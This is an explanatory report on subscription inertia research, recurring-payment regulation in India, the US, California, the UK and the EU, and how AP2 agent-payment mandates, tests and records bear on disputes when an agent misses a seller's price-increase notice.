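The study used transaction records from a large US card network for August 2017 to December 2021. It followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, for two years. In each case the bank had replaced the card 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. Around a replacement, the services lost about 8 percent of their original subscribers per month, compared with 2 percent in other months. Few of these people seem to have switched to another card, since the number of grocery and gas purchases on the new cards soon returned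 to normal.

To estimate what this inertia is worth to sellers, the economists built two models. In one, subscribers forget about the subscription and consider canceling in only 18 percent of months on average. In the other, they pay attention every month but find canceling a nuisance. Inertia raised revenue by an average of 87 percent in the first model and 120 percent in the second. The first model's estimates ranged from 14 percent for one service to 230 percent for another, whose subscribers stayed 14.2 months but would have left after 3.9 if they had paid attention. Requiring an active choice every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue in either model.

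In these records, a subscriber who was glad the service ended looks the same as one who wanted to keep it but forgot to enter her new card. Both count as decisions to leave in the inattention model. About 20 percent of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back during the study, so some lapses may have been accidental.

In *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study, Strulov-Shlain points out that the right remedy also depends on why people fail to cancel. A reminder helps someone who forgot, while an easier cancellation procedure helps someone put off by the effort. A shopping agent could help with both problems.

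When an open mandate expires, payments stop until the user acts, much as they do when a card is replaced. With six-month mandates, the coffee user would therefore choose every six months whether to keep paying, provided she looked at each renewal before approving it.

### A newspaper trial that ends by itself

Einav and colleagues studied people who had already subscribed, so they could not observe anyone whom automatic renewal had deterred from subscribing. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) could observe such people in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* because they randomly varied the offers that 1,389,869 readers saw at a European newspaper's paywall in 2018. Some offers were for a trial that became a paid subscription unless the reader canceled, and others were for a trial that ended unless the reader renewed. Trials lasted two or four weeks and cost either nothing or €0.99.

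Offering automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who subscribed during the trial period by 35 percent. For several months afterward, the newspaper still had more paying subscriptions among readers offered automatic renewal, because many who had joined did not cancel. After about a year, it had fewer. By 20 months after the trials, the number of readers who had ever subscribed was 23 percent lower in the groups offered automatic renewal.

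Many people kept paying for subscriptions that were of little use to them. More than half of those who remained subscribed after an automatically renewing trial did not visit the site in the next two weeks. The researchers estimate that an inert subscriber who wants to cancel has an 85 percent chance of failing to do so in any month. But they estimate that about nine in ten inert readers knew this about themselves, and many avoided the offer for that reason.

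The newspaper earned more from automatic renewal at first, but by month 16 the difference in total revenue was no longer statistically significant. Only 6,196 of the 1.39 million readers subscribed, so the large percentages describe changes in a small group. An earlier draft, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2023), reported reductions of 24 percent in subscriptions and 10 percent in subscribers, so articles about the experiment may quote either set of figures.

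The two studies are compatible, because inertia can nearly double what a seller earns from its existing customers while automatic renewal drives away others who would have joined. Inertia is harder to anticipate for an agent's user, who has a lifetime's experience of forgetting things herself but very little of what her agent misses. She may therefore be less cautious about automatic renewal than the newspaper's readers were.

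### India's rules for recurring payments

On October 1, 2021, new rules from India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, took effect for recurring card payments. Customers had to register each recurring payment, called an e-mandate, with an additional authentication step, such as a one-time code. They also had to approve every payment above ₹5,000 (about $67, according to Apgar's 2021 *Reserve Bank of India Mandates New Rules for Recurring Subscriptions*).

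Nearly four weeks after the rules took effect, 60 to 70 percent of standing instructions were failing, according to an unnamed industry source quoted in Rediff's *New recurring payment norms* (2021). That is one person's estimate, but the head of the Payments Council of India also confirmed the disruption, and recurring payments to foreign merchants were not working at all. The central bank had already postponed the rules by six months and refused to delay them another month. Most banks were still not ready, and some large ones finished so late that payment companies could not fully test the process. Much of the early damage therefore came from unprepared systems, not from customers declining to approve payments.

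Apple responded by telling customers that card payments for subscriptions might fail, but payments from a prepaid Apple balance would continue until the money ran out. So a rule meant to give customers more control over charges encouraged some of them to use a payment method where no bank checks each deduction. A wallet that suddenly required AP2 mandates from merchants that could not handle them might have the same effect.

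Subscription businesses objected to the rules themselves as well as to their launch. The Wire's *RBI's New Rules for Auto Debit Unwittingly Threaten Digital Journalism* argued that the rules endangered news sites funded by their readers. PYMNTS's *Did RBI Rule ‘Kill’ Recurring Payments in India?* quotes Praveen Gopal Krishnan of The Ken, one such site, as writing that the central bank had "effectively killed" recurring payments by adding layers of consent.

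That turned out to be an exaggeration. Customers had registered more than 62.5 million mandates by June 2022 (Saha, 2022, *RBI enhances limit for e-mandates on credit/debit cards to Rs 15,000*). But the central bank tripled the ₹5,000 limit that month, after customers complained about having to start payments themselves. The number of mandates does not show how many subscriptions people lost by accident, or how many unwanted charges the rules prevented.

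The Reserve Bank of India's current framework, *Digital Payments* (2026), issued on April 21, requires card issuers to notify customers at least 24 hours before most charges. If the customer ignores the notice, a payment of up to ₹15,000 goes through. The limit is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills, where an interrupted payment could do more harm. India requires an active choice at the start, then treats silence as permission for payments within these limits.

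A coffee subscription would be far below either limit. A charge at a higher price would fail if the customer had registered a fixed amount, or a variable amount with a maximum below the new price. The maximum has to be in the e-mandate itself, because the framework exempts these payments from any other limits the customer has set, including a general spending limit on the card.

Under the framework, the notice comes from the issuer, which gains less than the seller does if the customer overlooks it. The notice must state the merchant, amount, date and mandate number, so an agent could read it much more reliably than a roaster's friendly email. But the customer also has to authenticate herself to refuse a charge. An agent that cannot complete that step can only warn her, and she may have less than a day to respond.

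The 2026 framework also lets issuers connect existing mandates to a replacement card, which removes the interruption that Einav and colleagues studied. The central bank is stricter about stored card details. Business Standard's *RBI consolidates card payment rules, reinforces safeguards on tokenisation* (2026) reports that the bank now requires explicit consent before anyone creates a payment token for a renewed or replacement card.

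### Card network rules and subscription statutes

Card networks have tried both approaches to free trials. In 2019, Mastercard began requiring sellers of physical goods to get the cardholder's approval at the end of a trial before billing her. Under this rule, if the coffee user tried the $90 grinder for 30 days and then ignored the roaster's message, the roaster could not charge her card. Visa's 2020 rules instead require consent at sign-up and a reminder at least seven days before the trial ends, so the charge would go through if she ignored the reminder.

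In the United States, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) requires sellers who use negative options online to disclose the important terms before taking a customer's billing details, get her express informed consent before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges. The act does not require new consent at each renewal, so a user who knowingly accepted automatic renewal at $10 can keep paying $10 for years without making another decision.

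The FTC's October 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule would have required sellers to get separate consent to the negative option and to make canceling as easy as signing up. The final version left out a proposed annual reminder. On July 8, 2025, six days before sellers had to comply with the rule's main provisions, the Eighth Circuit vacated it because the FTC had not prepared a preliminary economic analysis that the law requires for rules with large costs. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the consent requirements were a good idea.

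The FTC has continued to enforce ROSCA. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The agency began work on a new rule in early 2026. Its original 1973 rule is still in force but covers only plans like book clubs. Under that rule, members must have at least 10 days to refuse a selection, so a coffee-of-the-month club could not give them only 48 hours.

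California's Automatic Renewal Law is stricter than ROSCA. Since July 1, 2025, it has required sellers to send an annual reminder and to give notice of a price change between 7 and 30 days before it takes effect. The roaster's weekend notice would be too short. But a customer who ignores a proper notice can still pay $18, because the law requires affirmative consent to the renewal terms but not to each increase. If the seller never got that consent, goods it sends under the plan count as a gift.

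The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 provides for reminders before a trial ends and at least every six months during a subscription that renews monthly. Consumers also get a new 14-day right to cancel when a trial becomes a paid subscription or a contract renews for a year or more. The government postponed these rules from spring 2026 until at least that autumn, so designers should check which provisions are in force. Einav and colleagues also modeled a six-month interval, but in their model a subscription ends if the customer does nothing, whereas under the British rules it continues.

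| Rule | What the customer must do | What her later silence does |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard's 2019 trial rule | Approve billing when a trial of physical goods ends | Prevents the card charge |
| Visa's 2020 trial rule | Consent at sign-up | Lets the charge go through after a reminder |
| India's e-mandate rules | Authenticate at registration and for payments above the limit | Lets smaller payments go through after notice |
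| ROSCA | Give express informed consent before the first charge | Lets the subscription continue |
| California's renewal law | Affirmatively consent to the renewal terms | Lets a price increase take effect after notice |
| The UK's 2024 act | Sign up after receiving the required information | Lets the subscription continue, with reminders |

Most of these rules make the first agreement clearer or cancellation easier, but still let sellers keep charging customers who say nothing. Requiring a closed mandate for every purchase would be stricter than almost all of them.

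### Which default costs the user less

Whether silence should mean yes or no depends on how much the user would lose from each mistake. Let *q* be the chance that she would accept a price increase if she considered it, *H* her loss if an unwanted increase goes through, and *D* her loss if a service she wants stops. When *q* is below *H*/(*H* + *D*), she loses less on average if silence counts as a refusal.

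If, like the newspaper's subscribers, she had an 85 percent chance each month of failing to act, she would pay an unwanted increase for 5.7 months on average. At $8 a month, that makes *H* about $45. Missing a coffee delivery might cost her $5 in inconvenience. Treating silence as no is then better unless the chance that she would accept the higher price is above 90 percent.

With health insurance, the same $8 increase costs her about $45 if she fails to act, but a lapse in coverage might cost an average of $2,000. Silence should mean no only if the chance that she would accept the increase is below about 2 percent. These costs are invented, but they show why one rule for every subscription would be a mistake.

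The calculation also leaves out the burden of frequent questions, which take time and can lead people to approve without reading. Einav and colleagues doubt that requiring a choice every month would be worthwhile. For digital services, they suggest requiring one only for accounts that nobody has used for a while. An agent buying coffee could similarly ask whether to continue after the user has postponed several deliveries.

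### When an agent can answer every notice

An agent can read and answer a notice for very little money, which weakens the main argument for treating silence as agreement. People accept automatic renewal partly to avoid making the same decision every month. If an agent can renew the $10 coffee within signed limits and refuse the $18 plan, the user keeps that convenience without giving the seller a right to rely on her silence.

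A reliable agent reduces the cost of both defaults, but it doesn't necessarily change which is better. Suppose the agent misses 5 percent of notices and the user would accept half of the increases. With the coffee figures above, treating silence as yes costs her an average of $1.13 per notice, and treating it as no costs 13 cents. For the insurance, treating silence as no would still cost an average of $50 per notice, because a lapse in coverage, though rare, is expensive. However good her agent is, she should get a separate warning before an important service stops.

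The share of notices an agent misses also depends on the seller. A roaster that profits from silence has a reason to send the notice on a Friday evening and bury the price in the last paragraph, while one that needs an answer has a reason to make the notice easy to find. In the newspaper experiment, when a trial was about to end automatically, the publisher emailed the reader a one-click renewal link about five days ahead and followed up several times if the reader didn't respond. Readers whose subscriptions renewed automatically had to phone, write or use a contact page to cancel.

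Sellers who need a yes may also pressure the agent to give one, which makes a signature-only term and tight limits more important. A low cost per reply does not justify requiring the agent to answer. If each reply costs 2 cents in computing and 200 strangers write every day, answering them all would cost the user $1,460 a year. If silence means no, her agent can ignore them at no cost.

The subscription studies offer little evidence about how agents fail. People forget at different times and for different reasons, but thousands of users may run the same agent, and a faulty update could make every copy miss the same price notice. If silence counted as agreement, the roaster would collect the increase from all of those users. If it counted as refusal, their coffee deliveries would all stop in the same week.

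Reliable agents could also change what sellers offer. If inertia raises a service's revenue by 87 percent, about 47 cents of every dollar its subscribers pay comes from inertia. The figure is about 70 cents for the service that depends most on inertia in the inattention model. Agents that canceled on time would remove much of that income. Such sellers might raise prices, stop offering free trials or refuse to deal with agents. Neither study modeled how sellers would set prices in response.

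## Testing the system and proving what was agreed

Even a good agent will miss some notices, so a designer should test before launch what the system does when it misses one. The roaster may make its claim months later, when the user can rely only on the records her system kept.

### Running the six cases

The tests need a mock roaster, wallet and payment processor, a clock the tester can move forward, and a test user with a $10 coffee subscription. She has signed an open mandate for at most $10 a month. The mock roaster should also have a test card on file, or the tests can't show whether the block on stored-card charges works.

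Each test has four steps:

1. Send the seller's message. Run the test once with an agent that never opens it and once with an agent that reads it but doesn't reply.
2. Move the clock past the deadline and the next two billing dates, since a charge may come weeks after the notice.
3. Have the seller try to collect with no mandate, with the old $10 mandates and with any payment details it has.
4. Check the signing log, the wallet's log and the card account.

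| Case | Seller's message | What the agent fails to do | Expected protocol result | Expected payment result | Claim that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's offer | "Your $18 plan starts in 48 hours unless you decline." | Open the email | No mandate and no receipt | None; the stranger has no card | None with a sound legal basis |
| A change to a contract | "Your plan costs $18 from Sunday unless you decline." | Reply | No mandate for $18; the wallet rejects the old ones | None; the stored-card charge fails | $8 a month, if the original terms allow it |
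| Automatic renewal | "Your plan renews for a year at $120 unless you cancel." | Cancel | The open mandate has expired and nobody signs a new one | None; the stored-card charge fails | Up to $120, if she agreed to renewal at the start |
| Goods not rejected | "Keep this new bag and we will bill you $18." | Report the wrong delivery | No mandate for the new bag | None; the stored-card charge fails | Usually none if she never ordered it; possibly $18 if it replaced her usual bag |
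| An undisputed invoice | "You owe $54 unless you object within 30 days." | Object | No mandate; any bill-paying tool stops at the price mismatch | None; the stored-card charge fails | $54, with her silence as evidence |
| Continued use | "Using our ordering service after Sunday means you accept $18." | Stop its hourly requests | The requests succeed but create no mandate | None; the stored-card charge fails | $8 a month, on the argument that use is acceptance |

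A test passes if nobody signs a mandate for the disputed purchase, no money moves, and someone who wasn't there can work out what happened from the records. It can pass even if a legal claim remains, since AP2 can't prevent one, but the system should tell the user about the claim.

The tester also needs a case that should succeed. If the user approves an $18 order on her trusted surface, the payment should go through. Without this check, a broken wallet that rejects every payment would pass all six tests.

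The wallet's limit is ordinary code, so a few exact amounts are enough to test it. A payment of 1000 cents should pass, while 1001 and 1800 should fail. The agent's behavior varies from run to run, so testing it takes many more runs. Even if 100 runs produce no unwanted mandate, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

Designers can combine these tests with a more general security scan. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that detects how an AP2 system is set up and selects suitable checks, including whether its roles have consistent settings and whether it withstands attacks. They evaluated the scanner only on their own test system.

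### When an acknowledgment looks like acceptance

A seventh test covers an agent that replies automatically. The roaster writes, "Please confirm your new $18 plan, or decline by Sunday." The agent's mail software answers, "Thank you, your message is confirmed," meaning only that the email arrived. The protocol and payment results should be the same as for any other price change, because the reply contains no signature. But the roaster can now argue that the agent accepted the plan in words.

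The tester should check whether the software can send replies such as "received", "all set" or "sounds good" without the user's approval. Ordinary code should instead supply a fixed text, such as "This automatic reply confirms receipt only. It does not accept any offer or change."

Even this wording carries some risk, because a reply might be somewhat better evidence of notice than the delivery records the employer relied on unsuccessfully in *Rickes*. If the agent doesn't need to acknowledge a message, it is safer to send a refusal or nothing.

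### Which records to keep

| Record | What it can help prove | Who else may have a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandates, open and closed | Which order the user's or agent's key approved | The roaster |
| Payment Mandates, open and closed | The approved amount, payee and card | The wallet, card network and processor |
| The roaster's signed order | The price and terms links it offered | The roaster |
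| Receipts | Whether each party accepted or rejected a mandate | The party that issued the receipt |
| The full terms, saved at signing | Whether they contained a silence clause | The roaster |
| The seller's notices, with email headers | What it proposed and when the message arrived | The roaster and the mail provider |
| The agent's replies and refusals | What the agent told the seller | The roaster and the mail provider |
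| A log of every signature | How many mandates exist | The company that runs the trusted surface |

The software must save each mandate together with its disclosures. For any field that an agent can hide from a recipient, the signed text contains only a hash, and the value is in a separate piece of data called a disclosure. The roaster's entire signed order can be such a field. A user who saved only the signed text might have a valid signature but be unable to show that the signed hash stands for a $10 bag.

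AP2 calls for storing mandates in their original compact form, because even an added space would change the hash. The hash in a receipt covers the mandate as the recipient received it, so the agent should save the exact version it sent to each party. It should also save the public keys in use at the time, because if the roaster later replaces its key, nobody can check an old signature without the old public key.

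The security requirements in Aviv and colleagues' analysis include keeping usable evidence, which means that mandates, orders and receipts must stay available, attributable and protected against tampering. AP2 doesn't specify how long to keep them. Under section 2-725 of the UCC, a party normally has four years to sue over a sale of goods, so a US system should keep its records for at least that long after the last delivery.

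The user also needs a copy that the agent company doesn't control. If she blames the company for missing the $18 notice, it may hold most of her evidence. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm note, argues that the greatest legal uncertainty is between users and the platforms that pay on their behalf. According to Goodwin, Visa requires agent companies to preserve transaction records, but a notice that never led to a transaction may fall outside that duty.

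She should be able to open her copy without the agent. Massar points out in *Agentic Protocol Fragility* that AP2 gives a person no way to cite an old mandate or start a dispute except through an agent. A plain export with the price, date and seller of each order would let her write to the roaster or her bank herself.

### AP2's dispute checks, in order

When a purchase leads to a dispute, AP2 requires five checks on its mandates and receipts. For the user's last $10 order, they work as follows:

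1. Verify the Checkout Mandate under the same rules the roaster had to follow at the time of the purchase. The signatures must be valid, the order's hash must match, and the order must fit the limits in any open mandate.
2. Compute the hash of the signed order again from the order itself, without relying on the value written in the mandate.
3. Compare the hash in the roaster's receipt with the hash of the closed Checkout Mandate. If they match, the receipt belongs to this mandate.
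4. Verify the Payment Mandate under the payment processor's rules, using the order's hash from the Checkout Mandate. This connects the payment to the $10 order.
5. Compare the hash in the payment receipt with the hash of the closed Payment Mandate.

The mandates may have expired by the time anyone runs the checks, so the person checking should ask whether each mandate was valid when the parties used it, although AP2 doesn't spell this out. The fourth check refers to a short set of rules about whether the payment token fits the order. Those rules leave out the wallet's duty to check the limits in the open Payment Mandate, so a careful arbitrator should check those limits too.

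Once all five checks succeed, AP2 treats the contents as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". The mathematics doesn't prove what the user saw, because a faulty screen could have shown something else.

AP2 version 0.2 leaves the rest of the dispute procedure out of scope, including how long the parties must keep evidence and how they obtain it from one another. It suggests that a later version could let someone request a Checkout Mandate automatically using the `transaction_id` from the Payment Mandate.

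Version 0.1 included an illustrative table of who might be liable when something went wrong. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* (2026), the table covered users who dispute their own purchases, wrong items (whether or not the user had approved them), merchants that fail to deliver, stolen accounts and intercepted messages. Under the specification, liability was to fall on a party such as the user, merchant or card issuer, and on the AI agent only if one of its essential decisions was wrong. None of these cases involved a seller that treats silence as agreement, so the table would have helped little with the $18 plan even when it was current.

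### What a valid mandate proves

A valid mandate proves that a particular key was used to sign particular content, not that the user understood it. A purchase can also satisfy every term of a mandate and still not be what the user wanted. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight within all the user's stated limits but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. A user who set a $20 limit for coffee could likewise argue that she was allowing for tax and delivery, not for a new price. To judge that argument, a court would need to know how the limit was explained on her screen, so a copy of the screen is worth keeping with the mandate.

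In *ADRP*, Stone (2026) proposes a dispute procedure for transactions between agents and starts from the same distinction. Valid cryptographic proofs don't show that the parties did what their contract required. The proposal is one person's draft and has no official status.

### What a missing mandate proves

A missing mandate for $18 is good evidence that the user didn't agree, but only if a mandate was the sole way to agree and the records are complete. Otherwise, she may have agreed another way, such as by chat, or the mandate may have been lost.

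A calculation shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose an arbitrator initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the user agreed to $18. Let *r* be the share of such agreements that people make by mandate, and *c* the chance that a signed mandate is still in the records. If a search finds no mandate, the chance that she agreed becomes (1 − *rc*)/(2 − *rc*).

| Share of agreements made by mandate (*r*) | Chance the records still contain it (*c*) | Chance she agreed, after a search finds nothing |
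|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 2% |
| 100% | 60% | 29% |
| 50% | 98% | 34% |

The inputs are invented, but they show that good record keeping can't make up for an open second route, and that closing that route is of limited use if records go missing.

A signature log can make gaps easier to detect. Each entry should have a number and contain the hash of the entry before it, so that deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Someone could still cut off the most recent entries. To guard against this, the software can regularly send the latest hash to the user by email or to another outside party.

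The wallet company can add independent evidence by stating that it received no Payment Mandate for $18. A Checkout Mandate could still exist, since the agent could have approved an order without paying for it. But the roaster would have received that mandate and would have a strong reason to produce it.

None of this directly addresses a silence clause. Unless the contract says that only a signature counts as agreement, the roaster can admit there is no mandate for $18 and argue that it didn't need one.

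### Who has to prove authorization

If the roaster sues for unpaid coffee, it normally has to prove that a contract exists and what price the user agreed to. If the money has already left her account, she can also ask her bank for a refund, and payment law then determines what the bank must prove.

Under Article 72 of PSD2, when a payer denies authorizing a payment, her provider must prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and had no technical fault. A record that someone used her card or app is not necessarily enough to show that she authorized the payment. Agentic Payment Research's *Regulation and Compliance* explains that authentication checks the payer's identity, while authorization requires her consent.

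The new Payment Services Regulation is stricter. In the agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026), the provider must prove authorization itself, and even strong authentication is not necessarily enough. The provider must also invite the user to explain what happened, and it can't conclude from her silence alone that she authorized the payment. She would have up to 18 months after the debit to report a problem.

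The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament provisionally scheduled its final vote on these rules for December 14, 2026. The main refund rules would then start to apply between about November 2028 and January 2029, depending on when the regulation is published.

US statutes also require a bank to prove that a consumer authorized an electronic transfer before holding her liable for it, and a card issuer must prove the same for a credit card charge. But according to Goodwin, if she has given an agent access to her account, Regulation E presumes that she authorized the agent's transfers, even if it exceeded her instructions. A credit card charge can count as authorized if the agent only appeared to have authority.

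Those rules suit a case where the agent wrongly buys the $18 coffee. When the agent does nothing, the bank can't rely on a payment by the agent, but it may point out that the user gave her card details to the roaster. So she should tell the bank in writing as soon as she withdraws the roaster's permission to charge her.

A café may be worse off because Article 4A of the UCC, which covers commercial payment orders, lets a business and its bank agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, a payment order generally binds the café even if nobody there authorized it.

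Card networks have their own rules for who bears the loss. Chargeflow, a company that handles card disputes for merchants, explains that the card issuer decides whether to credit the cardholder and which category of dispute applies. The issuer pays the credit first. The merchant then loses the sale and pays a fee unless it wins the dispute or the issuer is liable for fraud.

The category the user chooses for her dispute affects which evidence matters. If she reports the $18 charge as fraud, the roaster can answer with records of two years of deliveries to her address. If she reports a wrong amount, her signed order for $10 is directly relevant.

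### The dispute over the $18 plan

Suppose the roaster takes payment only through AP2. It shipped three of the usual bags after the agent did not answer its notice, and it now claims $54 for them. The user drank the coffee and accepts that she owes $30 at the old price, so only the remaining $24 is in dispute.

If there is no signature-only term, the roaster presents its notice, a log showing that the agent's mail server accepted it, and the subscription terms. The user presents her last $10 order with its mandates and receipts, and they pass all five checks. Her wallet company confirms that it received no mandate for $18. The arbitrator can be fairly sure that $10 was the last price she signed for, but the roaster says she accepted $18 by staying silent. If the subscription terms don't mention price changes, she will probably owe $30. If they contain a 48-hour silence clause, a US court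 might award the full $54.

Now suppose the first signed order included a signature-only term, and both sides' signatures covered it. The roaster can prove its notice arrived, but under the contract, silence means no. The roaster needs a closed mandate for $18 or a separate signed waiver, and it has neither. The wallet company's statement and the signature log support the user, and she will probably owe $30.

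No court appears to have decided such a case, so the outcomes below are inferences from the contract rules. Other facts could change either outcome.

| What the records show | Without the term | With the term in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The original terms don't mention price changes | Probably $30 | Very probably $30 |
| The original terms contain a 48-hour silence clause | Possibly $54 in the US; probably only the old price in Germany | Probably $30 if both sides signed the term later; uncertain if one order contains both clauses |
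| The agent signed three $18 orders under a $20 limit | Probably $54, which the wallet has already paid | Probably $54, since each order has a valid mandate |
| The user paid the first $18 invoice by bank transfer | The roaster can argue that she accepted the new price | The roaster can argue that she waived the term |

If the roaster had charged a stored card instead, the user would have to recover the $24 herself. Few people would sue over that amount, so holding the money may matter more than having the better argument. If 10,000 of the roaster's customers were in the same position, the disputed total would be $240,000, which could be enough to interest a consumer group or a regulator.
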